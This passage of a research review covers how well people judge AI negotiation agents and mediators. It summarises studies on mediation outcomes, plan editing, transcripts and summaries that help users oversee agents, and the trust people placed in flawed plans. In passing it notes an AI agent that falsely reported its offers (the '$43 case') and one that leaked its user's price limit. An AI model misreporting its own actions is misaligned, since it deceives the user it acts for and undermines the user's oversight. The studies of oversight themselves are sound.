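Hale and Gratch (2026) scored outcomes in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a heated dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The two sides could settle on a refund, the removal of bad reviews, and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

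The dispute ended without a deal in 47% of cases with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI suggested trades between issues at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its advantage over humans in total points seemed to grow when the two sides' priorities differed more, which gave them more to gain from trading, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). That analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show whether the AI was better than no mediator.

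The scores also depend on people knowing what they want. When Hale and Gratch asked the sellers for their priorities again after the dispute, the new answers correlated with the original ones at only 0.58 on average. Some sellers may have changed their minds, and others may never have had firm priorities. Either would make it harder for them to tell whether a deal was good.

One-sided advice may make people choosier. In *Choose Your Agent*, players who used the Advisor accepted 40.3% of their opponents' offers, while players who could have used it but didn't accepted 49.8%. The researchers suggest that the AI's reasoning led people to apply stricter standards. But players chose whether to use the Advisor, so those who did may have been pickier to begin with. The extra refusals also don't seem to have earned them much, since groups with the Advisor did only slightly better than groups without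 AI.

*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) compared two AI coaches with a plain handbook among 267 people preparing to negotiate. The handbook left people feeling more empowered than either AI coach did, and they found it easier to use. Interviews suggested that people wanted an overview first, while the specially designed coach gave its advice one turn at a time. The study did not measure how good their deals were.

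### People trusted plans that looked sensible

A user can also check an agent's plan before it acts. Consultations at the start raised payouts in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but language models played the users. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or exchanging currency. None involved bargaining, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

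Involvement helped when there was a mistake that people could fix:

- **Currency exchange.** The plan squeezed two transactions into one step, so the agent missed one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan. With editing, 10–13% did.
- **A trip to Japan.** The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people checked each step, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

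Editing made results worse when the plan was already good. In a task about setting alarms, success fell from 89–95% to 75–82% when people could change the plan. Across all six tasks, people who could do both succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who could do neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

Three of the six plans had flaws, but most people trusted them. The clearest case is the currency plan, which failed every time unless someone edited it. Among people who couldn't edit it, 80–89% trusted it to give the right result. A credit card task is weaker evidence of misplaced trust because the agent usually succeeded despite an imperfect plan.

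He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. Involvement made people less confident but no better at telling when to trust the agent.

A bargaining plan can be plausible in the same way. "Open at $60, come down slowly and don't go below $40" might sound sensible to the lamp seller. But if the buyer would pay $80, the seller gives up half of the $40 surplus by opening at $60.

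One proposal from He and colleagues, which they didn't test, is to let the agent do a trial run so that people see a plan's results before deciding whether to step in. Trial runs may not be enough, since results varied widely in Imas and colleagues' used-car experiment even though participants could run unlimited simulations.

### Which aids to judgement have people tried?

| Information | What the lamp seller might learn | Tested on people? |
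|---|---|---|
| Market price | Similar lamps sell for $65 | Only in purchases they imagined making themselves |
| Rejected offers | The buyer refused to pay $55 | Apparently not |
| Transcript | The agent revealed the $40 limit | Only with agents doing other kinds of work |
| Strength of the other model | The buyer had a better agent | Apparently not |

Project Deal came closest to testing the first and third, because participants saw the results of four markets side by side and could read some of the conversations. But Anthropic did not compare these participants with people who lacked this information.

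Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin studies show that a comparison price can strongly affect how satisfied people are. People also respond to other facts about a purchase. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), fifteen people, including two of the researchers, played shoppers whose agent had found a product or hotel. A card showed the price relative to the shopper's limit, along with the return policy, availability and evidence about the product. People then chose whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy.

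People's answers shifted sharply with the information on the card, and "ask first" was the most common choice. People also differed in fairly consistent ways. The experiment measured how much freedom people would give an agent and had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the card helped them recognize a good price.

A list of offers, including rejected ones, could expose some of an agent's false reports if the software compiled the list rather than the agent. In Pan and colleagues' $43 case, the list would have shown that the agent never offered $42. The list would be less useful for working out the other side's limit, because a buyer who refuses $55 may be bluffing.

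A full transcript contains the most information, but much of it is irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents using the web and found that people needed only about a quarter of the steps to check the answer. The paper's tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and keeps the agent's searches and filters. For example, a user who asked for the cheapest flat in a city could see that the agent had searched the wrong place.

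Fourteen people tried the tool, which made checking faster and easier. The researchers measured this on tasks that people completed correctly, so the result doesn't show that more people caught mistakes.

Other studies suggest a transcript could even create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people. A summary built around the task's requirements helped people find errors the most, and a flowchart of the agent's process helped the least. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A transcript of polite, competent-looking haggling might reassure the lamp seller in the same way.

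People may catch more errors by following an agent's work as it happens than by reading about it later. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people who followed an agent step by step caught errors they would have missed in a later review. But a user who follows every offer loses much of the time that delegating was supposed to save. In practice, people may check only samples. In interviews cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 software developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing all of it.

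Researchers testing a transcript would also need to measure more than satisfaction. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that a more transparent AI could lower people's trust and their sense of success in a hiring negotiation. In a low-stakes version, transparency still raised the score a language model gave the negotiation.

**Strength of the other model.** Telling users that the other side had a stronger agent might prompt them to check whether they got a bad deal, but it could also make them suspicious of a good price. Even an accurate label could mislead them, because a model can be a strong buyer and a weak seller, as Qwen3-Max was in Liang and Xu's study. A label would be more useful if it described how the model performs in the role it is playing.
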